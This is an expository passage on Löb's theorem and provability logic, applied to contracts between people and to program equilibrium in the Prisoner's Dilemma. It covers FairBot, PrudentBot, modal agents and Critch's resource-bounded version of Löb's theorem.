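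A chain that doesn't loop back on itself also proves none of its statements on its own. Suppose Ann will sign if it is provable that Ben will, and Ben will sign if it is provable that Cara will, but Cara has promised nothing. For example, let C be 0=1, let B be □C and let A be □B. PA proves □C → B and □B → A, since each has the form P → P. But C is false, and if PA is sound, so are B and A. Such a chain lets us prove that Ann and Ben will sign only if we can prove the statement at its end by other means. If PA proves C, it proves □C and hence B, and then □B and hence A.

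A finite chain fails because the last person has made no promise, but an infinite queue has no last person. Suppose PA proves, as a single sentence about all n, that person n signs if it is provable that person n + 1 will. If it is provable that everyone signs, then for each n it is provable that person n + 1 signs, and so person n signs. "Everyone signs" therefore follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem, PA proves it, even though the queue contains no cycle.

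The remaining kind of failure is harder to see, because both conditionals are true. Let B be 0=1 and let A be □B. PA proves □B → A trivially. The other conditional, □A → B, is □□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. This is true if PA is sound, and PA+2 has it as an axiom, but PA doesn't prove it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, since it requires PA to prove both conditionals, and A and B are in fact both false.

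Many people find this requirement unreasonable at first. One reader of *Intuitive cooperation*, a story in which two players ask a trustworthy adviser about each other, was sure he would never tell anyone that 2 + 2 = 3, so he thought he could safely say "if I tell you that 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3". Someone pointed out in reply that a person can contradict himself about one thing without asserting that 2 + 2 = 3. If PA proved a contradiction, it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 3, so for PA the same conditional amounts to a claim of consistency, which is much stronger than the reader's claim about himself.

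### Promises that depend on there being no proof

So far every promise has been triggered by a proof. Suppose now that Ben is more trusting than Ann. He signs unless it is provable that she won't, while she still signs exactly when it is provable that he will:

⊢ A ↔ □B, ⊢ B ↔ ¬□¬A

Such sentences exist by the simultaneous fixed-point theorem, which *On the Provability Logic of HA (2022)* describes as a well-known extension of the theorem for one equation. It covers any number of equations, as long as the unknown sentences occur only inside boxes. One solves the first equation for its own unknown, treating the other unknowns as letters, then substitutes the result into the remaining equations and repeats until no unknowns are left. The solution is again unique up to provable equivalence, and *A primer on provability logic* notes that uniqueness also holds for arbitrary sentences of arithmetic.

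We can find the solution level by level, since the lower levels determine the value of every box:

| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □B | true | false | false | false |
| A | true | false | false | false |
| □¬A | true | false | false | false |
| B | false | true | true | true |

At level 0 both boxes hold automatically. This makes A true, and it makes B false because Ben has his "proof" that Ann won't sign. At level 1, □B fails because B failed at level 0, and □¬A fails because A held there. The failures at level 0 remain below every later level, so the values never change again. A has the same values as □⊥, and B has the same values as ¬□⊥:

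⊢ A ↔ □⊥, ⊢ B ↔ ¬□⊥

If PA is sound, A is false and B is true, so Ben signs and Ann doesn't. PA proves neither that A is false nor that B is true, because either proof would amount to a proof of PA's own consistency.

We can check this quickly. According to *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability (2018)*, an equation in GL of the form p ↔ □F(p) has the solution □F(⊤), where ⊤ is any trivial truth such as 0=0. Putting Ben's equation into Ann's gives A ↔ □¬□¬A, so the solution is □¬□¬⊤, or □¬□⊥, which we already know is equivalent to □⊥. For the original contract, the equation is A ↔ □□A, and the solution □□⊤ is a theorem, as it should be.

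Ann doesn't sign, even though Ben will. To prove that he will, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of ¬A, and if PA is consistent, it never proves that any statement is unprovable in PA. Ben's trusting promise therefore doesn't get Ann to sign, because she requires a proof that he will. If he wants her signature, he would do better to make the stricter promise she made.

The table below shows the outcomes for other combinations of promises. The last column gives the weakest system in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 that proves what both people do. The outcomes assume that PA is sound.

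| Ann signs exactly when | Ben signs exactly when | A is equivalent to | B is equivalent to | Outcome | Proved in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that Ben signs | PA proves that Ann signs | ⊤ | ⊤ | both sign | PA |
| PA proves that Ben signs | PA doesn't prove that Ann won't | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ | only Ben signs | PA+1 |
| PA proves that Ben signs | PA doesn't prove that Ann signs | □⊥ | ¬□□⊥ | only Ben signs | PA+2 |
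| PA proves that Ben signs | PA proves that Ann won't | □□⊥ | □⊥ | neither signs | PA+2 |
| PA doesn't prove that Ben won't | PA doesn't prove that Ann won't | ⊥ | ⊥ | neither signs | PA |

The last row is the most surprising, because two trusting people refuse each other. Let M be ¬A (Ann won't sign) and N be ¬B (Ben won't sign). Negating both sides of the equations gives M ↔ □N and N ↔ □M. The two refusals form a Löbian circle, so PA proves both. Critch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for programs that cooperate unless they find a proof, within a length limit, that the opponent defects. If the limit is large enough, two such programs defect against each other. They report that many readers had expected this "nicer" kind of program to cooperate more easily.

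The combination in which only Ben signs is much harder to settle when proofs have a length limit. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the trusting program would cooperate and the demanding one would defect, as in the unlimited case, but they could not prove it. A proof apparently has to account for a search that reaches the limit without finding anything, while the other program cannot prove that this happens. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report that they resolved the problem with a proof they checked in Lean 4, a programming language for computer-verified mathematics.

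### Different proof systems

Ann and Ben may disagree about what counts as a proof. If Ann accepts proofs in a system S₁ and Ben accepts proofs in a system S₂, their promises are □₁B → A and □₂A → B, where □₁ and □₂ stand for provability in S₁ and S₂. We can't apply the theorem directly because the two boxes differ.

Barasz and colleagues state what the two systems need to have in common. There must be a base system for which Löb's theorem holds, everything provable in the base system must be provable in both S₁ and S₂, and the base system must be able to prove the relevant facts, including the two promises. PA will do as the base system if S₁ and S₂ both contain its axioms. With □ for provability in PA, the argument is:

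1. ⊢ □₁B → A and ⊢ □₂A → B, by hypothesis.
2. ⊢ □B → □₁B and ⊢ □A → □₂A, because every PA-proof is also a proof in S₁ and in S₂.
3. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A ∧ B, by the theorem for a single system.

Ann and Ben each look for a proof in their own system, and the proof they need already exists in PA, so they don't have to trust or even know each other's additional axioms. *Intuitive cooperation* says that both systems need only include some basic arithmetic, which is right as long as that arithmetic is enough for Löb's theorem and for proving the promises. By the same argument, Ann and Ben can use different codings for formulas and proofs if PA proves that a proof under one coding can be translated into a proof under the other.

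The systems can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of PA+1, which adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA, and PA+¬Con(PA), which adds □⊥. No consistent system contains both axioms, but a person who relies on one system and a person who relies on the other will still sign, because both systems contain PA.

However, relying on PA+¬Con(PA) is dangerous with other partners. Suppose that Ben signs exactly when PA proves 0=1, so he never signs if PA is consistent. PA+¬Con(PA) has □⊥ as an axiom, so it proves that Ben signs. If Ann accepts that proof, she signs alone. The circle needs only the common base system, but Ann is protected against signing alone only if what her own system proves about Ben is true.

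Using a stronger, sound system can improve the outcome. In the mixed case, Ann refused because PA could not prove that the trusting Ben would sign. Suppose she instead accepts proofs in PA+1, while Ben still signs unless PA proves that she won't. PA+1 proves B exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → B, so her new promise is A ↔ □(¬□⊥ → B).

1. ⊢ □A → (□¬A → □⊥), because proofs of A and ¬A combine into a proof of ⊥.
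2. ⊢ □A → (¬□⊥ → B), from line 1, since B is equivalent to ¬□¬A.
3. ⊢ □□A → □(¬□⊥ → B), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. ⊢ □A → □(¬□⊥ → B), from line 3 by internal necessitation.
5. ⊢ □A → A, from line 4 and Ann's promise.
6. ⊢ A, by Löb's theorem.

So Ann signs. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that she won't, so Ben signs as well. His promise is the same as before, and PA still doesn't prove that he signs. But PA+1 does prove it, and Ann now accepts proofs in PA+1.

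## Programs that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

Ann and Ben's contract says nothing about what either of them gains by signing. Suppose that each does best if only the other signs, and that both would rather have two signatures than none. They are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two players whose separate interests lead to a result that both dislike. Each player cooperates (C) or defects (D) without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs, with the row player's first:

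| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that rational players should still be able to cooperate. As Barasz and colleagues report his argument, my opponent is as rational as I am and faces the same problem, so my opponent will reach the same conclusion I do. We will either both cooperate and get 2 or both defect and get 1, so I should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later named this reasoning "superrationality". It works only if the two players think alike, which a player usually can't check. But if the opponent is a computer program whose text the player can read, the player can check the text.

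### Choosing a program instead of a move

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered games in which each player submits a program that makes their move. Each program can read the other as a file, so its move can depend on the other's text. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and its formal development to Tennenholtz.

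The simplest programs ignore the opponent. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots are in program equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other, but new equilibria also become possible. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

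In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Tennenholtz's second theorem uses the same trick to show that any pair of strategies, possibly random ones, that gives each player at least that much is the outcome of some program equilibrium. Both players submit the same text, which assigns each of them a part and defects against anyone who submits something else. The result can be unfair. For example, if the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, they get 1 and 2.5 on average, and some program equilibrium produces this outcome. So cooperation can be stable, but it is only one of many outcomes that program equilibria can produce.

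Players rarely see each other's exact code, which is an obvious objection to this setting. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the 2014 paper, accept that this would be unusual even between programs. They defend the assumption as a limiting case, since real players normally know something about each other and game theory often assumes that they know nothing. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational players will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. They regard people's ability to read each other as only slightly analogous to reading source code, and they don't think the results apply straightforwardly to governments or companies either. This caution seems right, because the arguments below need PA to prove exactly how each program works, and it isn't clear that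 a good guess about the opponent would give most of the benefit of a proof.

### Why copying and simulating aren't enough

CliqueBot's weakness is that it responds to its opponent's text rather than its opponent's behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to a copy's code, which doesn't change how the copy runs but makes the original defect against it. LaVictoire and colleagues found a historical example. Howard (1988) and R. Preston McAfee (1984) invented CliqueBot independently, but Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other.

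Programmers could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but they would have to foresee every partner. It would be better for the program to determine how its opponent behaves. The natural way is to run the opponent's code to see what it does against the program, then make the same move. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot. But when two such programs meet, each simulation requires another, so neither program ever makes a move.

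In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) considers Tennenholtz's equilibrium fragile and proposes a simple program that escapes this loop. Levine describes programs of this kind as having a small probability of acting without simulating anything. Suppose that a program cooperates outright one time in a hundred and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. However, such a program also cooperates with DefectBot one time in a hundred. Levine reports that proponents find this approach more robust and less mind-bending than the one through Löb's theorem. Programs that rely on Löb's theorem need no random choices and never cooperate with a program that defects in return.

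### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot. Then for every program X,

⊢ FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, which the diagonal lemma allows. A more practical difficulty is that a search through all PA-proofs never ends if there is nothing to find, so no real computer could run FairBot as defined and then defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their programs as formulas of arithmetic. "X cooperates with Y" means that the sentence X(Y) is true, and "X defects against Y" means that it is false. (A program that gives up after a certain length of proof does always make a move, and the results carry over to such programs if the limit is large enough.)

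PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot doesn't cooperate with FairBot, so PA, if sound, cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot defects.

Now let two people write FairBots independently, perhaps in different languages. Call the programs FB₁ and FB₂, let A be "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂", and let B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". From the definitions,

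⊢ A ↔ □B, ⊢ B ↔ □A

These are Ann's and Ben's promises from the original contract. They form a Löbian circle, so PA proves A and B, and the two programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished 2012 draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission. If the two programs have identical text, A and B are the same sentence, and the equations reduce to ⊢ A ↔ □A. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is then equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so Löb's answer to Henkin shows that it is provable. Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that the programs are the same, and prefer the proof that keeps A and B separate, because it doesn't rely on the programs making the same move.

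Two FairBots cooperate only if PA can prove what both programs do, which is a much weaker condition than having identical text. A FairBot written in BASIC and one from recursion theory cooperate, while CliqueBots that differed in this way would not.

### What "unexploitable" rests on

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its own copies, which cooperate back. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves X(FB), the statement that X cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot is also unexploitable if what PA proves is true.

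So the guarantee depends on only part of PA's soundness, which Levine states as the condition that PA prove only true facts about the outputs of the programs in question. Consistency is enough against an opponent that finishes its computation. If X halts and defects, PA can prove this by checking the finite run, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that X cooperates. But an opponent that itself searches for proofs may never finish, and then a consistent system can prove false statements about it, as PA with the false axiom □⊥ did about Ben in the last section. A FairBot that relied on that system could be exploited.

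PA itself can't prove this guarantee. The claim that X doesn't exploit FairBot is FB(X) → X(FB), which is equivalent to □X(FB) → X(FB). By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only if it proves that X cooperates. If X is DefectBot, the implication reduces to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. PA therefore doesn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 does.

Unexploitability also makes cooperation stable. Suppose two unexploitable programs cooperate with each other, and one player considers submitting a different program. The new program could get 3 only by defecting while the opponent's program cooperates, which never happens because the opponent's program is unexploitable. The player can therefore get at most 2, which they already get. Every such pair is a program equilibrium, even if the two programs are of different kinds.

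### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, which would also have cooperated if FairBot had defected. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, since FairBot could have had 3. They designed PrudentBot to do better. It cooperates with X when it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot.

The second search tests whether X discriminates at all between the programs it meets. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, and with provability in PA+1 written in terms of PA as before, the definition is

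⊢ PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

To work out PrudentBot's matches level by level, we first need to know how each opponent treats DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at every level, and DefectBot never cooperates with itself. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, which is only at level 0. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0, because its first search succeeds exactly when □⊥ holds and its second always succeeds.

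The second search therefore succeeds at every level when the opponent is DefectBot, FairBot or PrudentBot. At level 0 the condition ¬□⊥ fails, so the conditional inside the box holds, and at later levels it holds because all three opponents defect against DefectBot. For CooperateBot the conditional holds at level 0 but fails from level 1 onwards, so the boxed conditional holds at levels 0 and 1 and fails from level 2 onwards.

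| Opponent X | PB(X) is equivalent to | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | □⊥ | true | false | false | false | D |
| CooperateBot | □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | D |
| FairBot | □FB(PB) | true | true | true | true | C |
| PrudentBot | □PB(PB) | true | true | true | true | C |

In the third row, FairBot's own equation is FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB), so the two programs form a Löbian circle and PA proves that both cooperate. The fourth row is Henkin's equation again. PrudentBot defects in the first two rows, but PA cannot prove this in either case. The proof requires PA+1 for the first row and PA+2 for the second.

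The next table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it plays against the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against each of these five opponents. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable because it cooperates only after finding a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates. A FairBot and a PrudentBot are therefore in program equilibrium with each other. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that this pair is a strong equilibrium, meaning that the two players couldn't improve on it even by acting together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because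 two defectors would gain by both switching to cooperation.

### Is it wrong to defect against CooperateBot?

Many people feel that FairBot behaves better here, because PrudentBot takes advantage of CooperateBot's trust. Barasz and colleagues reply that this imagines a trusting person where there may be none. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Nobody thinks they should cooperate in return by going out and infecting people. *Intuitive cooperation* makes the same point with an opponent that is a rock resting on the "cooperate" button.

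Barasz and colleagues also give two cases in which the answer would change. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and adjusted its mutations accordingly, you might well negotiate with it. If you cared about viruses as much as about your friends, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second point is the stronger part of the reply. The payoffs are supposed to cover everything the player values, including kindness to the opponent, so someone who would feel bad about getting 3 from a trusting person isn't playing for these payoffs. The reply shows that a theory of this game can't recommend 2 over 3 when nothing else depends on the choice, not that you should defect against trusting people.

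### Why the second search needs a stronger system

It would be simpler to use PA for both searches. Call the resulting program PB₀:

⊢ PB₀(X) ↔ □X(PB₀) ∧ □¬X(DB)

PB₀ defects against its own copies. Like PrudentBot, it cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds. When it meets a copy of itself, its second search is therefore for a proof of ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. The sentence □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, so

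⊢ PB₀(PB₀) ↔ □PB₀(PB₀) ∧ □⊥

The right-hand side holds at level 0 and fails at every later level, because □⊥ does. If PA is sound, the two copies defect. PB₀ and FairBot also defect against each other, because PA doesn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. In the story in *Intuitive cooperation*, a reliable adviser can't promise that he will never say a particular falsehood, so the player has to ask a second adviser who can vouch for the first.

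It matters that the second search uses a stronger system than the first, since using PA+1 for both fails just as using PA for both does. The PA+1 version cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □□⊥ holds, so against a copy of itself, its second search looks for a PA+1 proof of ¬□□⊥. That statement expresses the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 doesn't prove. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) remarks that the details of which proofs a program searches matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot.

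Barasz and colleagues observe that a system well above PA+1 would work even better for PrudentBot's second search, and would make PrudentBot no easier to exploit, since only the first search protects it from exploitation. For example, a FairBot that accepts proofs in PA+1 cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □□⊥ holds, so PA+2 proves that it defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 does not. PrudentBot's second search therefore doesn't find that proof, and PrudentBot and this FairBot defect against each other, although both are unexploitable and each cooperates with its own copies. If the second search used PA+2, they would form a Löbian circle and cooperate.

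### Modal agents

These programs all follow the same pattern. Each decides on the basis of what is provable about the opponent's moves, either against itself or against some simpler program. Barasz and colleagues call such programs modal agents. Let p stand for "the opponent cooperates with me". A modal agent of rank 0 is a program X with a formula φ, built from boxes and connectives, such that for every opponent Z

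⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X))

Every p in φ must be inside a box, so that X's action depends only on what is provable about Z. The formula for an agent of higher rank may also include sentences about how Z acts against particular modal agents of lower rank. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, with the formulas ⊤, ⊥ and □p. PrudentBot has rank 1, because its formula includes a sentence about how the opponent acts against DefectBot.

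When two modal agents meet, substituting one agent's formula into the other's gives an equation in which the unknown sentence occurs only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem supplies its solution. Arbital's *Modal combat* explains that the agent cooperates if that sentence of arithmetic is true and defects if it is false. The level method can therefore decide every match between modal agents. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that does this efficiently, although no program could carry out the proof searches themselves. Duclaux and colleagues report that A. M. Berns formalized modal agents in the proof checker Lean in 2026, with proofs of unlimited length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) describes machine-checked results for nine programs that search for proofs of limited length.

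The formula may also mention the agent's own move, because the fixed-point theorem can always remove it. Take the cautious promise from the last section, written as a program that cooperates if PA proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's:

⊢ X(Z) ↔ □(X(Z) → Z(X))

If we write p for Z(X), the solution is □p. Substituting □p for X(Z) turns the right-hand side into □(□p → p), which is equivalent to □p by Löb's theorem, so the program is equivalent to FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* describes other definitions that turn out to be equivalent in the same way, and conjectures that every agent of rank 0 that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is FairBot. The FairBot that accepts proofs in PA+1 is a counterexample. Its formula is □(¬□⊥ → p), so it has rank 0. It is unexploitable if PA is sound, and it cooperates with itself. But it isn't equivalent to FairBot, because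 against DefectBot its formula reduces to □□⊥, while FairBot's reduces to □⊥.

Modal agents respond only to behaviour. Suppose PA proves, for every opponent, that the programs Y and Y′ make the same move against it. Then PA also proves that a modal agent X makes the same move against Y as against Y′, because X's formula contains only sentences about its opponent's moves, and provably equivalent sentences can replace each other inside boxes. CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Let Y′ be CliqueBot's program with a comment added, so that it still compares its opponent with the original text of CliqueBot. Y′ makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent, but CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against Y′.

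PrudentBot's question about DefectBot may look like a clumsy addition that a cleverer formula could avoid. Barasz and colleagues prove that no agent of rank 0 can do what PrudentBot does. If such an agent X reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot (CB):

1. ⊢ X(FB), because otherwise FairBot wouldn't cooperate.
2. ⊢ □X(FB), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. ⊢ FB(X), from line 2 and the definition of FairBot.
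4. ⊢ CB(X), because CooperateBot always cooperates.
5. ⊢ FB(X) ↔ CB(X), from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ φ(FB(X)) ↔ φ(CB(X)), from line 5, because provably equivalent sentences can replace each other.
7. ⊢ X(FB) ↔ X(CB), from line 6 and the definition of X.
8. ⊢ X(CB), from lines 1 and 7.

FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with X. FairBot would have defected if X had, but its actual behavior against X is the same as CooperateBot's. An agent can detect the difference only by checking how its opponent acts against another program.

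### Three obstacles to a best agent

PrudentBot improves on FairBot against the programs in the table, but no program can do best against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with all other programs. Such an opponent recognizes X by its code rather than its behavior, so one might exclude it by allowing only modal agents. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles that remain even under that restriction.

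TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards cooperating with DefectBot, which every sensible program avoids. CooperateBot gets 2 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. More generally, if any modal agent treats X and Y differently, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. Some of these opponents follow reasonable rules. For example, an agent that cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot could be meant to protect unconditional cooperators. Against this agent, FairBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 1. PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot therefore depends on the absence of opponents like this one.

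JustBot causes a different problem. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

⊢ JB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

FairBot's definition has the same right-hand side, so JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they can't distinguish the two, and none of them can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares texts can exploit JustBot by cooperating with the exact text of FairBot and defecting against everything else. JustBot cooperates with this program and gets 0.Looking only at results against modal agents therefore doesn't distinguish JustBot from FairBot, although only FairBot is unexploitable.

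The third obstacle is a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. Write □ᴷ⊥ for ⊥ with K boxes in front of it, and W for the member of the family with number K:

⊢ W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W))

The first part states that PA+K is consistent, and the second states that PA+K proves that X cooperates with W. If PA is sound, the first part is true, so it doesn't change how W responds to a given proof, but it does affect what others can prove about W. PA+K doesn't prove its own consistency, so it never proves that W cooperates with anyone. For K = 0, this means PA never proves that W cooperates, so FairBot and PrudentBot defect against W, and W defects against them.

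Barasz and colleagues state the general result that a modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot (W) for every large enough K. They left out the proof because it was too long for the paper, but the level method gives a short one. The sentence □ᴷ⁺¹⊥ holds at levels 0 to K, so at those levels W defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. A modal agent's move at any level depends only on lower levels, so X treats W at level K exactly as it treats DefectBot. X defects against DefectBot at every level from some point on, and we choose K beyond that point, so X defects against W at level K. W's search succeeds at a level above K only if X cooperates with W at level K and at every later level that the search covers. The search therefore fails, and W defects against X at every level.

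CooperateBot cooperates with every member of the family and gets 2 each time. A FairBot that accepts proofs in PA+(K+1) does the same against the member with that K, since PA+(K+1) proves that PA+K is consistent, but it fails against members with a larger K. Any agent that defects against DefectBot therefore also defects against some opponents that would have cooperated if it had.

These results rule out an agent that is best against every modal opponent, but Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that no reasonable standard exists. They suspect that PrudentBot is good enough against the agents one might expect to meet, which either ignore predictions about their opponent or use them sensibly, and they don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They may well be right, but the theory of modal agents provides no way to measure how likely an opponent is. They leave open whether one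 can make this judgement precise.

### Games with more than one good outcome

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a favourable case, because mutual cooperation is the obvious result for two players to aim at. Barasz and colleagues admit that their methods help less in other games, because the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but don't solve it. They also list games with more than two players as an open problem, for example one in which three programs must agree by majority on how to divide a prize and lose it if they can't.

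A small example shows where the difficulty lies. Ann and Ben want to spend the evening together. Ann prefers the theatre and Ben the cinema, but each would rather go to either place with the other than stay at home. Ann's program goes to the theatre if PA proves that Ben's program does. Failing that, it goes to the cinema if PA proves that Ben's program does, and otherwise it stays at home. Ben's program makes the same two searches in the opposite order. At level 0 every search succeeds, so each program makes its first choice, and the later levels follow from that:

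| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's program | theatre | cinema | home | home |
| Ben's program | cinema | theatre | home | home |

Both stay at home. If Ben's program had made its searches in Ann's order, PA would have proved that both go to the theatre. So the programs meet if Ann and Ben agree on the order beforehand, but FairBot was supposed to make such agreements unnecessary. Ben could instead submit a program that always goes to the cinema, and Ann's program would go there too. But Ann could likewise submit one that always goes to the theatre, and if both do this, the programs go to different places.

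## The same result with limits on proof length

Barasz and colleagues gave FairBot an unlimited search for proofs, which no real computer could finish when no proof exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that some readers of their paper therefore worried that the results might not carry over to finite computations. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Andrew Critch recalled that people he knew expected programs with a limited search to cooperate too. He had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious, since a result is sometimes hard to write up because it is false. He then found a proof, which he released as a preprint (Critch 2016) and published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019).

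### A FairBot that stops

Write □ₖP for the sentence "P has a proof of at most k characters". Characters are a better measure than lines because a single line can be as long as one likes, whereas there are only finitely many strings of k characters. FairBotₖ, or FBₖ, goes through all of them. It cooperates with X if one of them is a proof that X cooperates with FairBotₖ, and otherwise it defects:

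⊢ FBₖ(X) ↔ □ₖX(FBₖ)

If the limit is too low, the program can't prove even obvious facts. FairBot₁₀ defects against CooperateBot because ten characters are too few to prove that CooperateBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues, who discuss a similar example with DefectBot, say that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be enough in any reasonable proof language.

Even when k is large, it seems that FairBotₖ should defect against a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. That proof would have to show that the other program finds a proof that the first one finds a proof, and so on. This seems to need infinitely many steps, which don't fit into k characters, so both searches should fail.

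This argument is wrong but very persuasive. Critch remarked in the preprint that everyone he had asked either guessed the wrong outcome or gave an invalid argument for the right one. Critch and colleagues later put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% of them predicted defection. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests the result is hard to guess.

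Löb's proof uses a sentence λ that refers to its own provability, so it doesn't have to follow the two searches step by step. This leaves open whether Löb's argument still works when every proof in it has to be short.

### Why one fixed limit is not enough

Löb's theorem can fail if □ is replaced with □ₖ for a particular k, say a million. The modified theorem would say that if ⊢ □ₖP → P, then ⊢ P. Suppose PA is consistent. Then no string of up to a million characters is a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, and PA can verify this by checking every such string. It therefore proves ¬□ₖ(2 + 2 = 5), and so □ₖ(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5, but it doesn't prove 2 + 2 = 5.

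For each k, PA can prove that it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5 of length at most k, though the proofs it needs get longer as k grows. PA has no single proof that covers every k, because such a proof would establish PA's consistency. Critch's theorem therefore requires one proof that works for all large k, which is why he calls it parametric.

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length that increases with k. Where the limit is a longer expression, we write it in angle brackets. The theorem states that if f grows fast enough and, for some k₁,

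⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□⟨f(k)⟩p(k) → p(k))

then there is a threshold k̂ such that

⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k)

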